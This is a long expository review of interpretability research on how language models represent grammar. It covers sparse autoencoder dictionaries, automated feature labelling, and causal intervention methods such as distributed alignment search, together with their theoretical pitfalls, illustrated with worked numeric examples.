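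Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero and λ is 1. There are several ways to describe the hidden state (3, 4):

| Active features | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 at 3, feature 2 at 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| feature 3 at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| feature 3 at 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

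The first two descriptions are both exact, and the penalty favours the one with a single feature. It also shrinks that feature from 5 to 4.5, because the lower penalty outweighs the added error. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK, for example, has no penalty. Its encoder keeps the *k* highest activations for each hidden state and sets the others to zero.

Suppose feature 1 means "noun", feature 2 means "plural" and feature 3 means "plural noun". The hidden state alone doesn't show whether the language model combined two concepts or used one, so the sparsity penalty determines which interpretation we get. Linguists would consider the choice between them a real question about grammar. Although the formula contains no linguistics, it leads to the same choice whatever the language model does.

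Sparse autoencoders attract people because nobody has to supply a list of categories. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that activates on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, a subject no one would have thought to train a probe for.

### Grammar in the dictionary

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that serve the same grammatical purpose in several languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a model trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they also trained an ordinary probe on Universal Dependencies labels. They then estimated how strongly each feature influenced the probe's output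 and kept the 32 most influential.

These lists overlapped by up to 50 per cent across languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. At 50 per cent, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the Llama probes' performance fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent.

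Although the dictionary needed no labels, Brinkmann and colleagues chose features from it by their effect on probes trained on a labelled treebank, so they could find only features relevant to the treebank's categories. The sharing of features is still a discovery about the models, because the procedure allowed the French and Hebrew probes to rely on entirely different ones. The features also fitted the treebank's categories imperfectly. Those for singular number and masculine gender had 40.6 per cent in common, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent between concepts, perhaps because pronouns and adjectives often mark number and gender together.

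In a further test, the researchers had Llama translate sentences while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed present tense to past or singular to plural. But they had picked each feature by hand and tuned its strength, some concepts needed more than one feature, and some translations became nonsense. A feature with a large effect on a probe also did not always affect what the model wrote.

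Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that parts of speech do not each have a feature of their own. They used a dictionary of 131,072 features for a late layer of Llama-3-8B and trained probes to sort words into the 17 Universal Dependencies classes from the features alone.

| What the probe received | Accuracy | Average F1 over classes |
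|---|---|---|
| features of layer 30 | 88% | 0.78 |
| hidden states of layer 30 | 92% | 0.84 |
| word vectors before any context | 88% | 0.78 |
| features of layer 30, random labels | 54% | 0.42 |

A set of 498 features did almost as well as the whole dictionary, but the group of features that covered each class also activated on many words of other classes. The groups' average exclusivity was 0.27, where 1 means that a group activates only on its own class and 0.06 is chance. Determiners and other small classes needed fewer features than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a class with few words can be covered by one feature per word, without any feature for the general category.

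The most sobering result is in the third row of the table. The features came from a layer near the end of Llama, after the model had processed the context, yet they identified word classes no better than the vectors Llama assigns to isolated pieces of text. Bondielli and colleagues reply that they wanted to locate the information, not to build a better probe. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether Llama has no unified category of noun or has one that the dictionary broke up.

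Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the distinction between singular and plural in more depth. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, they found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed the plural features from the subject in phrases like "the men in the park", the model switched to singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect. They concluded that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark, which linguists call a privative system. They found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

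This finding could interest a linguist, because the labels *singular* and *plural* don't imply any asymmetry. Lakretz's recurrent network had one crucial unit for the singular and one for the plural, so the asymmetry is not inevitable. The method may have contributed to it. If singular nouns are more common, an autoencoder with a limited number of active features can represent the singular with the constant *c* and use a feature only for the plural. Repeating the experiment without a dictionary would help rule this out.

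Agreement can be studied that way. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces most of the agreement signal in pythia-1b, a larger model of the same family, to 18 ordinary units and one attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier words. The paper also reports that this circuit works on natural sentences from Wikipedia. Individual units, which the sparse autoencoder was meant to replace, can apparently still be informative.

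### What each design can detect

A feature can represent a concept only if the encoder can activate it for the right hidden states. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements of concepts the common sparse autoencoder designs can represent.

Each feature of the ReLU encoder described above is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line in the two-number example. Suppose the language model uses the hidden states (6, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 8) for three different concepts. The middle one lies exactly halfway between the others, so no straight line can separate it from both. A ReLU encoder therefore can't have a feature that is active only for the middle concept.

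A TopK encoder with *k* = 1 keeps only the highest-scoring feature, which allows boundaries that a single threshold can't produce. If it uses the dictionary's own directions as weights, the three features score 3, 4 and 5 on the hidden state (3, 4), so only the third is active. On (6, 0) the scores are 6, 0 and 3.6, so only the first is active, and on (0, 8) they are 0, 8 and 6.4, so only the second is.

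The TopK design has a different limitation, because it allows the same number of active features for every hidden state, although some concepts vary along one dimension and others along several. The ReLU design can adapt the number. Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real networks, where each design missed concepts that broke its assumptions. They then built another design, SpaDE, to allow for both complications, and it found concepts that the others had missed. They write that an autoencoder of this kind "determines what can be seen at all".

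Kolen made a similar point about finite-state machines in 1994. Hindupur and colleagues go further by making falsifiable predictions about which design will miss which concept.

The encoder also affects the angles between features. Costa and Tolooshams showed that if the encoder and decoder share their weights and have no constants, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles. With separate weights, such features can keep overlapping. They found the same pattern in autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M. So if a linguist found the features for number and tense at right angles, the cause might be a setting of the autoencoder, not that the language model treats number and tense as independent.

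### Words as independent events

Elman's networks depended on memory of earlier words, but a sparse autoencoder receives one hidden state at a time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that the autoencoder's objective still contains an assumption about the sequence.

Their argument uses a standard equivalence. Minimising an error plus a penalty gives the same answer as looking for the most probable explanation of the data, if the probability of an explanation *z* before seeing the data is proportional to e^(−λ*R*(*z*)), where *R* is the penalty. This initial probability is called a prior. For a text of *T* words the penalties add up, so the probabilities multiply:

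*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) = *P*(*z*₁) × … × *P*(*z*_T).

Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are independent across words, meaning that the concepts present at one word carry no information about those at the next. They also assume that the typical number of active concepts stays the same throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues measured hidden states in two language models and found that neither assumption held. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of a hidden state, and the hidden states filled more dimensions as a text went on.

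A prior is only a starting preference, and evidence from the hidden states can outweigh it. If an autoencoder rebuilds its input accurately, its features must still encode the links between neighbouring words, but those links may be spread over so many features that nobody notices them.

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each hidden state into two parts. An attention step predicts one part from earlier hidden states, and a sparse code describes the other, which is new. They assume that only the new part is independent from word to word. On web text, the method reconstructed hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as accurately as the best ordinary autoencoder they tried.

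Lubana and colleagues compared the methods on garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong analysis. In "The old man the boat", *man* is a verb and *the old* is its subject, but most people first read *the old man* as a phrase. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence, the researchers averaged the features separately over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar these averages were. They reasoned that readers can't know the right analysis until they reach the object, so a code that represents both possible analyses should relate the verb to its subject in much the same way in both versions.

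The predictable part did this. The features of the ordinary autoencoders changed sharply between the versions, and a cluster analysis of those features grouped words by the misleading reading. A cluster analysis of the predictable part matched the correct reading.

The comparison is convincing evidence that two methods can organise the same hidden states differently, but weaker evidence that one of them found the syntax. The predictable part is a blend of earlier hidden states, so it changes slowly from word to word. A slowly changing code might give similar values for both versions even if it contained no syntax. Running the method on a network with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the blending.

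### Circles cut into pieces

Some concepts seem to be represented as curved shapes rather than single directions. Karkada and colleagues had found the months arranged in a circle, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They call such a shape a manifold. When they moved a hidden state gradually from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's answers changed gradually too, so the shape affects its behaviour.

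If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, a dictionary can describe them in two ways. It can have four features that point up, down, left and right, and describe each day as a mixture of two neighbouring features, or it can have a separate feature for each day. For a point halfway between up and right, the mixture needs two activations of about 0.71, with a total penalty of 1.41λ, while a separate feature needs one activation of 1, with a penalty of λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favours separate features if the dictionary has room for them. Each will be easy to name because it activates for a single day, such as Tuesday or Friday, but the list of features won't show that the days form a circle, which is the more interesting fact about how the model represents the week.

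Bhalla and colleagues call the second arrangement tiling. In practice they found a mixture of the two, in which many redundant features cover overlapping stretches of a curve. On artificial data with known shapes, the autoencoder captured each shape best with about four active features. With fewer it broke them up, and with more it spread them over too many features.

This may explain why two sparse autoencoders trained on the same hidden states from different random starting weights can end up with different dictionaries, since a circle can be divided in many equally good ways. A single dictionary is therefore a poor basis for an inventory of grammatical categories. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups of features that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. With this method they recovered known shapes and found some new ones.

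It isn't clear how much of grammar models represent along curves. Grammatical number is a weak candidate, because singular and plural are two values with nothing in between. The relations between words in a sentence are a better one, since results from the polar probe show that their type corresponds to an angle.

### Names, and networks that have learned nothing

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, or features, whose meanings still have to be identified. Because there are thousands or millions of them, a language model usually does the labelling. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model proposes a description of each feature based on the passages where that feature is most active. In the paper's example, four features are active on the word *growing*. Two of them concern its form, the *-ing* form of *grow*, and together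 the four capture the word's role in its sentence fairly well. This example is unusually clean, since most words have more active features, and some of those are hard to connect with the word's meaning at all.

Researchers can check a feature's description by testing whether it predicts where the feature is active. In one version, called fuzzing, they give a language model the description and some passages with marked words, and the model has to predict whether the feature is active on those words. Researchers often cite high scores on such tests as evidence that a dictionary has found something real.

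*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested that argument on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting hidden states, and had Llama-3.1-70B describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that nothing about the word stayed constant.

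A random network still gives each word its own recognisable pattern. A feature that detects one word is easy to describe and check, so it scores well. In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random models still responded to only one word or a few. The gap between trained and random models' scores was also wider in small models, so this problem is somewhat less of a concern for Solinsky and Pakhomov's work on Pythia-70M. Their interventions on verb agreement are better evidence in any case, because a network with random weights hasn't learned verb agreement that an intervention could disrupt.

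Even a name that scores well may be wrong. For example, a feature might be active on *dogs*, *tables* and *walks* but not on *children*. If its ten strongest activations happen to be plural nouns, the labelling model will probably call it "plural nouns", although "words ending in *s*" fits better. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare the set of examples that activate the feature with the set that people would put under the name. The mismatch is the share of examples that belong to only one set, as *walks* and *children* do here.

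The set of inputs that activates a feature may not match any human concept. On this view, saying that a feature responds to several unrelated things means that people have no single word for what activates it. The features that best match a given concept may be better described by a different one, so a search can give different answers depending on whether it starts from the concept or from the feature.

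Researchers can avoid choosing convenient names for features afterwards by fixing the names beforehand. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines its concepts as pairs of a word and a syntactic position, such as *actor* as subject, and measures how reliably a feature is more active when the concept is present. Ordinary TopK features scored lower than features trained to match these concepts. However, this test reintroduces the categories that the sparse autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

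### The case for new words

Perhaps we lack the words to explain these models. John Hewitt, who devised the structural probe with Christopher Manning, now argues this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The paper starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, which makes understanding a model a problem of communication. It proposes coining words, some to teach machines a precise human concept and others to teach people a concept that a machine already has. A good new word is general enough to be useful in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

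Elman hoped for a new vocabulary of this kind in 1991. One candidate for a new term is the class of ordinals and small numbers that Michael, Botha and Tenney found in BERT and ELMo, which English has no word for. Linguists have coined terms before, such as *phoneme* and *morpheme*, when existing ones were inadequate.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these are examples of humans teaching machines. Explaining how a network handles grammar would need a word through which people learn something they didn't know, which is much harder to demonstrate.

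New words also need something stable to refer to. If a second autoencoder, trained from different starting weights, divides the same hidden states differently, a word coined for a feature of the first may refer only to an accident of training. Bhalla and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who inspect single directions can "hallucinate" a meaning when only a group of features has one.

Bondielli and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their results on parts of speech, though they were not replying to Hewitt. They want researchers to test claims about features against established inventories of categories, instead of relying on the examples that activate a feature most. Researchers can check the claim that a feature marks adverbs against a treebank and find it false, but they can't do this with a newly coined word, which fits its own feature by definition. However, a researcher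 who accepts only established categories could never have reported the class of small numbers.

The two can be combined if new words have to meet the same standard as old ones. For example, a new word for BERT's class of small numbers is worth keeping if it predicts something beyond the clusters it was based on, such as which numbers BERT confuses with one another, and does so better than *cardinal* and *ordinal*.

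### When a prior is ad hoc

Every method in this section makes assumptions that affect what it finds, but an assumption is ad hoc only if it lacks independent support. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work on separating the factors behind a dataset, which showed that an unsupervised method succeeds only if its biases match the structure of the data.

The assumption of sparsity has some independent support. In the 1990s, long before anyone applied the idea to a language model, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding of natural images produces features much like the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* mentions a second argument, based on language itself. A concept such as "serendipitous" turns up rarely, so only a few of all possible concepts should be present at any one word.

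This argument applies better to vocabulary than to grammar. Every word belongs to a word class, nearly every English noun is either singular or plural, and a finite verb always has a tense. Because grammatical concepts like these are present all the time, a method that assumes concepts are rare may handle them worse than a concept such as bridges. That would fit the fragmented parts of speech that Bondielli and colleagues found.

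The settings are harder to defend than the principle, because researchers have to choose λ or *k*, and if they adjust it until the features look sensible, they reintroduce their own categories. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that whether a dictionary has captured a model's real units of meaning is "a matter of subjective human judgment". Choosing the setting by reconstruction error alone would avoid this, but low error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary.

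Lubana and colleagues come closest to showing how a prior can avoid being ad hoc. They measured how hidden states depend on earlier words before designing a method based on that dependence. They stated their new assumption, acknowledged that someone could reasonably reject it, and reported where it fitted badly. In a late layer of Llama, the part of the hidden states predictable from earlier words no longer dominated, and they suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may have the right bias there.

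A method designed to find slow-moving structure will tend to find it, however, so the best evidence for such a prior is a result that the design doesn't ensure. The researchers got one by giving Gemma-2-2B a long list of words produced by a random walk around a small network of linked words, such as *apple* and *car*. The links were arbitrary, so the model could only have learned them from the list. The predictable part reproduced the layout of the links much more clearly than the ordinary features did. When the researchers replaced the model's current position in that layout with another one, its next-word predictions changed to the new position's neighbours for four of the nine words. This success rate is modest, but none of the other codes they tried could redirect the model's predictions in this way.

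## Causal tests of grammatical explanations, and the proof that they need constraints

Replacing part of a hidden state, as Lubana and colleagues did, tests whether the network uses the information an analyst has found in it.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of unused information. A hypothetical copy of a language model has one extra unit, whose activation is 1 when the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy produces the same words as the original. A probe could still read the subject's gender from this unit without error.

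Lakretz and colleagues tested whether a network uses particular units by setting them to zero, but this mostly shows what goes wrong without them. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's hidden state with the same part of its hidden state for another sentence, so the analyst can predict a particular new output.

### Moving "plural" into another sentence

Suppose an analyst thinks that, to handle agreement, a network first computes whether the subject is singular or plural and then selects the verb. To test this, the analyst takes a base sentence that begins "The key next to the counter" and a source sentence that begins "The dogs next to the counter". If the analyst is right, copying only the result of the first step from the source to the base should make the network continue the base sentence with *are*.

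In an invented network whose hidden state has two numbers, the analyst suspects that grammatical number lies along the direction *a* = (0.6, 0.8). If *b* and *s* are the hidden states of the base and the source, the intervention changes *b* to

*b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*,

where *s*·*a* is the amount of *s* that lies along *a*.

| | Hidden state | Amount along *a* | Amount at right angles to *a* |
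|---|---|---|---|
| source (dogs) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| base (key) | (2, −4) | −2 | 4 |
| base after the swap | (4.4, −0.8) | 2 | 4 |

The swap adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives it the source's value along *a* and leaves everything else unchanged. The analyst then runs the network from the altered state. If the network still gives *is* the higher probability, the hypothesis about this direction is wrong, however accurately a probe can read number from it.

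A successful swap also makes the network wrongly treat one key as several. This kind of error matters to the account in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, on which a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about the property.

### From one swap to a whole algorithm

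One successful swap could be luck, so an algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of a network only if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. To say which interventions correspond, the analyst needs an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state as a new list of numbers of the same length. Some entries in the new list are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate result. In the example, the map turns the two original numbers into the amount along *a* and the amount at right angles to it.

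In symbols, the algorithm computes an intermediate value *v* = *f*(*x*) from the sentence *x*, and then an answer *g*(*x*, *v*). If the analyst takes the intermediate value from a source sentence *x*′, the answer becomes *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*′)). The alignment map φ rewrites the base's hidden state as (*u*, *r*) and the source's as (*u*′, *r*′), where *u* and *u*′ are the entries for the intermediate value. The analyst combines *u*′ with *r*, reverses the map, and runs the rest of the network, *F*. The algorithm passes the test if

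*F*(φ⁻¹(*u*′, *r*)) = *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*′))

for every pair of sentences. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which this equation holds.

Usually nobody knows in advance which direction to swap. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others, learns one. It keeps the network's weights fixed and starts with an arbitrary rotation of the hidden states. It then performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's answers, and adjusts the rotation by backpropagation so that the two agree more often.

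An early test used a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and his co-workers could not find groups of units that held the result for each pair. They did find these results after rotating the hidden states, as expected if the network used distributed representations.

Like a probe, the search can find only a category that the analyst has supplied, in this case through the algorithm.

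### Do questions and clefts share a mechanism?

In "I wonder what the lion ate", *what* is the object of *ate*, although it comes before the subject. Linguists call the displaced word a filler and the empty place after *ate* a gap. Clefts, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", also have a filler and a gap. Many linguistic theories hold that such constructions share an underlying structure.

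*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models also treat these constructions alike. It used seven constructions and two controls, all built from templates. Each sentence had two versions that called for different continuations.

| Type | Start of the sentence | Expected continuations |
|---|---|---|
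| embedded question | I know *who* / *that* the man liked | full stop / *him* |
| cleft | It was *the boy* / *clear* that the man liked | full stop / *the boy* |
| relative clause | The boy *who* / *and* the man liked | *was* / *him* |
| control: agreement | The *boy* / *boys* that the man liked | *is* / *are* |
| control: type of verb | Last night some man *ran* / *liked* | full stop / *him* |

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for each layer and word position, as in the worked example. In one experiment, they trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. They measured how much more likely the source's continuation became relative to the base's. Their main results come from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and two larger Pythia models behaved similarly.

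The directions transferred to constructions they had not been trained on. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in either control at every position. It was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both animate, such as *who*, or both inanimate, such as *what*.

Most of the categories came from linguistics. The researchers wrote the contrasting pairs, matched the positions across templates, and chose the seven constructions because linguists already group them together. But the result could have contradicted that grouping. If each construction had its own mechanism, a direction trained on six of them should have had no more effect on the seventh than on the controls.

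The second control also tests a simpler explanation, that the direction just makes a full stop more likely. This test is informative mainly at the verb, because the earlier words in the control sentences don't differ in any relevant way, so a swap there has little to transfer. At the verb, the filler–gap constructions showed a larger effect than the control, which is good evidence against the simpler explanation.

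Some findings were less predictable. The effect of animacy appeared even within a single construction, although the usual linguistic account gives animacy no important role. Directions trained on common constructions transferred slightly better, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions trained on other constructions. But directions trained on relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to grammatical differences between relative clauses and the other constructions. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and with only seven constructions it is easy to find a property that explains an exception.

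They also expected directions learned from one-clause sentences to work in two-clause sentences. These directions worked up to the first verb, lost much of their effect there, and recovered it as the second verb approached. The model may therefore have a less general mechanism than a grammar that treats every clause alike.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the test on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 12. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalisation ("The author, the teacher liked"), which is almost absent from speech to children. Their results suggest that the model may develop a shared mechanism, but one that varies with the words and constructions.

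Desai and Nair point out that children show signs of understanding filler–gap dependencies by 18 months, from far less language than the model needed. They conclude that human learners need biases specific to language. Children do need less data, but this doesn't show what kind of bias would let a model learn from as little. Children also see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, which the model could not do.

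### Any algorithm in any network

All these experiments restrict the alignment map to a rotation or a single direction. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without one, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as finite strings of text can.
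- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units and layers, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the state identifies the input. A swap then creates a combination that no input produces, such as the key sentence with a plural subject. When the analyst reverses the map, this combination has to become some hidden state, and the map can be built to determine which. Inputs produce only countably many of the uncountably many possible hidden states, so some unused state always leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the map is built to return such a state.

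The network then outputs *are*, as the algorithm requires, but only because the map has selected a state that leads to *are*. A map can be built in the same way for an absurd algorithm. Its first step checks whether the subject noun has an even number of letters. Its second step looks at the sentence again and chooses the correct verb if the check was right and the wrong verb if it was not. This algorithm always gets agreement right unless someone interferes with the check. By the theorem, any network that meets the five conditions for agreement implements this algorithm.

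An unrestricted alignment map gives the analyst much more freedom than the choice of regions that Kolen objected to in finite-state extraction.

### Perfect scores from random weights

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One experiment used indirect object identification, a task with texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is *Juana*. The algorithm checks whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA, so reversing the result of the check should switch the answer to the other name.

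The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't solve the task, so this result is separate evidence that a powerful map can itself supply the algorithm.

For the largest model, they also followed the maps through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely and neared perfect accuracy only at the end. An alignment therefore existed from the start, and training made a simpler map sufficient to find it.

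Sutter and colleagues found one way to detect the empty alignments. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently learned facts about particular names.

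### What should limit the map?

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map such as a rotation applies the same weights to every hidden state, so it has far less room to store a separate answer for each case. The restriction also has some independent support, because later layers multiply hidden states by weights and can therefore easily read information that lies along a direction. But allowing only linear maps amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which does not hold for some networks. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of its vector.

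Analysts who assume linearity may therefore miss a mechanism, while those who drop the assumption can find any mechanism they like. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. (Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but most searches have looked only for linear ones.)

A second option is to report accuracy together with the complexity of the map. Researchers had already tried this with probes. Besides using random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, they plotted accuracy against complexity or measured the length of the description a probe needed. None of these methods determines how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, but they still allow useful comparisons. If a trained network needs a much simpler map than a random network to reach the same accuracy, training must have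 contributed something.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements every algorithm for which there is a suitable map, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

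They illustrate this with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Their alternative circuit checks the first pair but works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without using that check. An analyst can calculate the missing result for the second pair from the first pair's result and the final answer. Described in these terms, the circuit matches the natural algorithm under every intervention, although it never compares the results for the two pairs.

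Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the natural algorithm, the child should also be able to compare a pair of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. An algorithm connected to the system by a contrived map gives no reason to expect this. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which linear searches for causal variables helped predict how models would handle variants of a task.

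This reply answers the name experiment well, because Sutter and colleagues' alignment with the random model failed as soon as the names were new. It is less clear how new a case has to be, because the same alignment passed an ordinary test on unseen sentences. Testing on a whole construction left out of training, as Boguraev and colleagues did, is considerably more demanding.

Geiger and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest that the contrived maps are very hard to learn. That was true of one algorithm on the pairs task, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but on the name task, training found perfect maps for random models.

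### More than one explanation can pass

Even with a restricted map, a successful test may not single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite results by Maxime Méloux and others showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can also have several alignment maps between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

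Sentences built from a single template can easily leave out the cases that distinguish two algorithms. For example, one algorithm might store the number of the subject and another the number of the first noun. In "The key next to the counter", the subject is the first noun, so every swap between sentences of this form gives the same result for both algorithms. To tell them apart, the analyst needs sentences such as "Next to the counter, the keys", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural.

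An exact match isn't always the best explanation either. Suppose a network follows a simple rule except on one unusual input. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may explain more, because it lets us call the odd case an error.

### When gender appears to control the verb

Linear maps can also produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes *is* and a feminine one takes *are*. The alignment they found connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, so they called it a parasite feature.

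The trick needs only two numbers. Suppose the first, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the network never uses it. The second, *n*, controls the verb, with negative values giving *is* and positive values giving *are*. An analyst maps (*g*, *n*) to (*g*, *n* − *g*), then swaps the first entry.

| | (*g*, *n*) | Rewritten as | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | *is* |
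| the woman | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | *is* |
| the man, with the woman's first entry | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | *are* |
| the woman, with the man's first entry | (−1, −3) | (−1, −2) | *is* |

The swap raises *g* by 2 and holds *n* − *g* fixed, so *n* also rises by 2. Gender now seems to control the verb, but the connection comes from the map. With a single direction halfway between the two axes, only half of the gender difference would carry over, which would leave "the man" at (0, 0), exactly between singular and plural. A rotation is therefore less prone to this error, but Sutter and colleagues prove that under stricter conditions it can produce a parasite too.

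They found one in Pythia-1b with a map that rotated the hidden state and then applied a linear transformation to just two of the resulting numbers. Swapping along one of these strongly affected the verb. Ordinary rotations also affected it somewhat, but less consistently.

This example would fool nobody, since the model normally writes *is* after "the woman". Their other main example is more worrying. Researchers had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Searches with rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly freer map appeared to find it. For example, moving "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps succeeded at a high rate.

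When Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 per cent. The model evidently didn't need the two dimensions to add, although models can sometimes compensate for a removed part. A plot also showed that the direction separating sums with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject–verb agreement, the two directions could coincide.

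Testing new examples alone may not catch this kind of mistake. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects would probably work for nouns the analyst had never tried, and so would the false link to the verb. Removing the direction, by contrast, shows whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it.

Boguraev and Mahowald worked on both this paper and the filler–gap study. The filler–gap directions are less suspect than the direction for carrying, because the study used the more restricted kind of map and tested it on constructions left out of training. But a direction that detects a filler could still become linked to a separate direction that favours a full stop. Researchers could test for this by removing the filler–gap directions and checking whether the model still handles questions and clefts.
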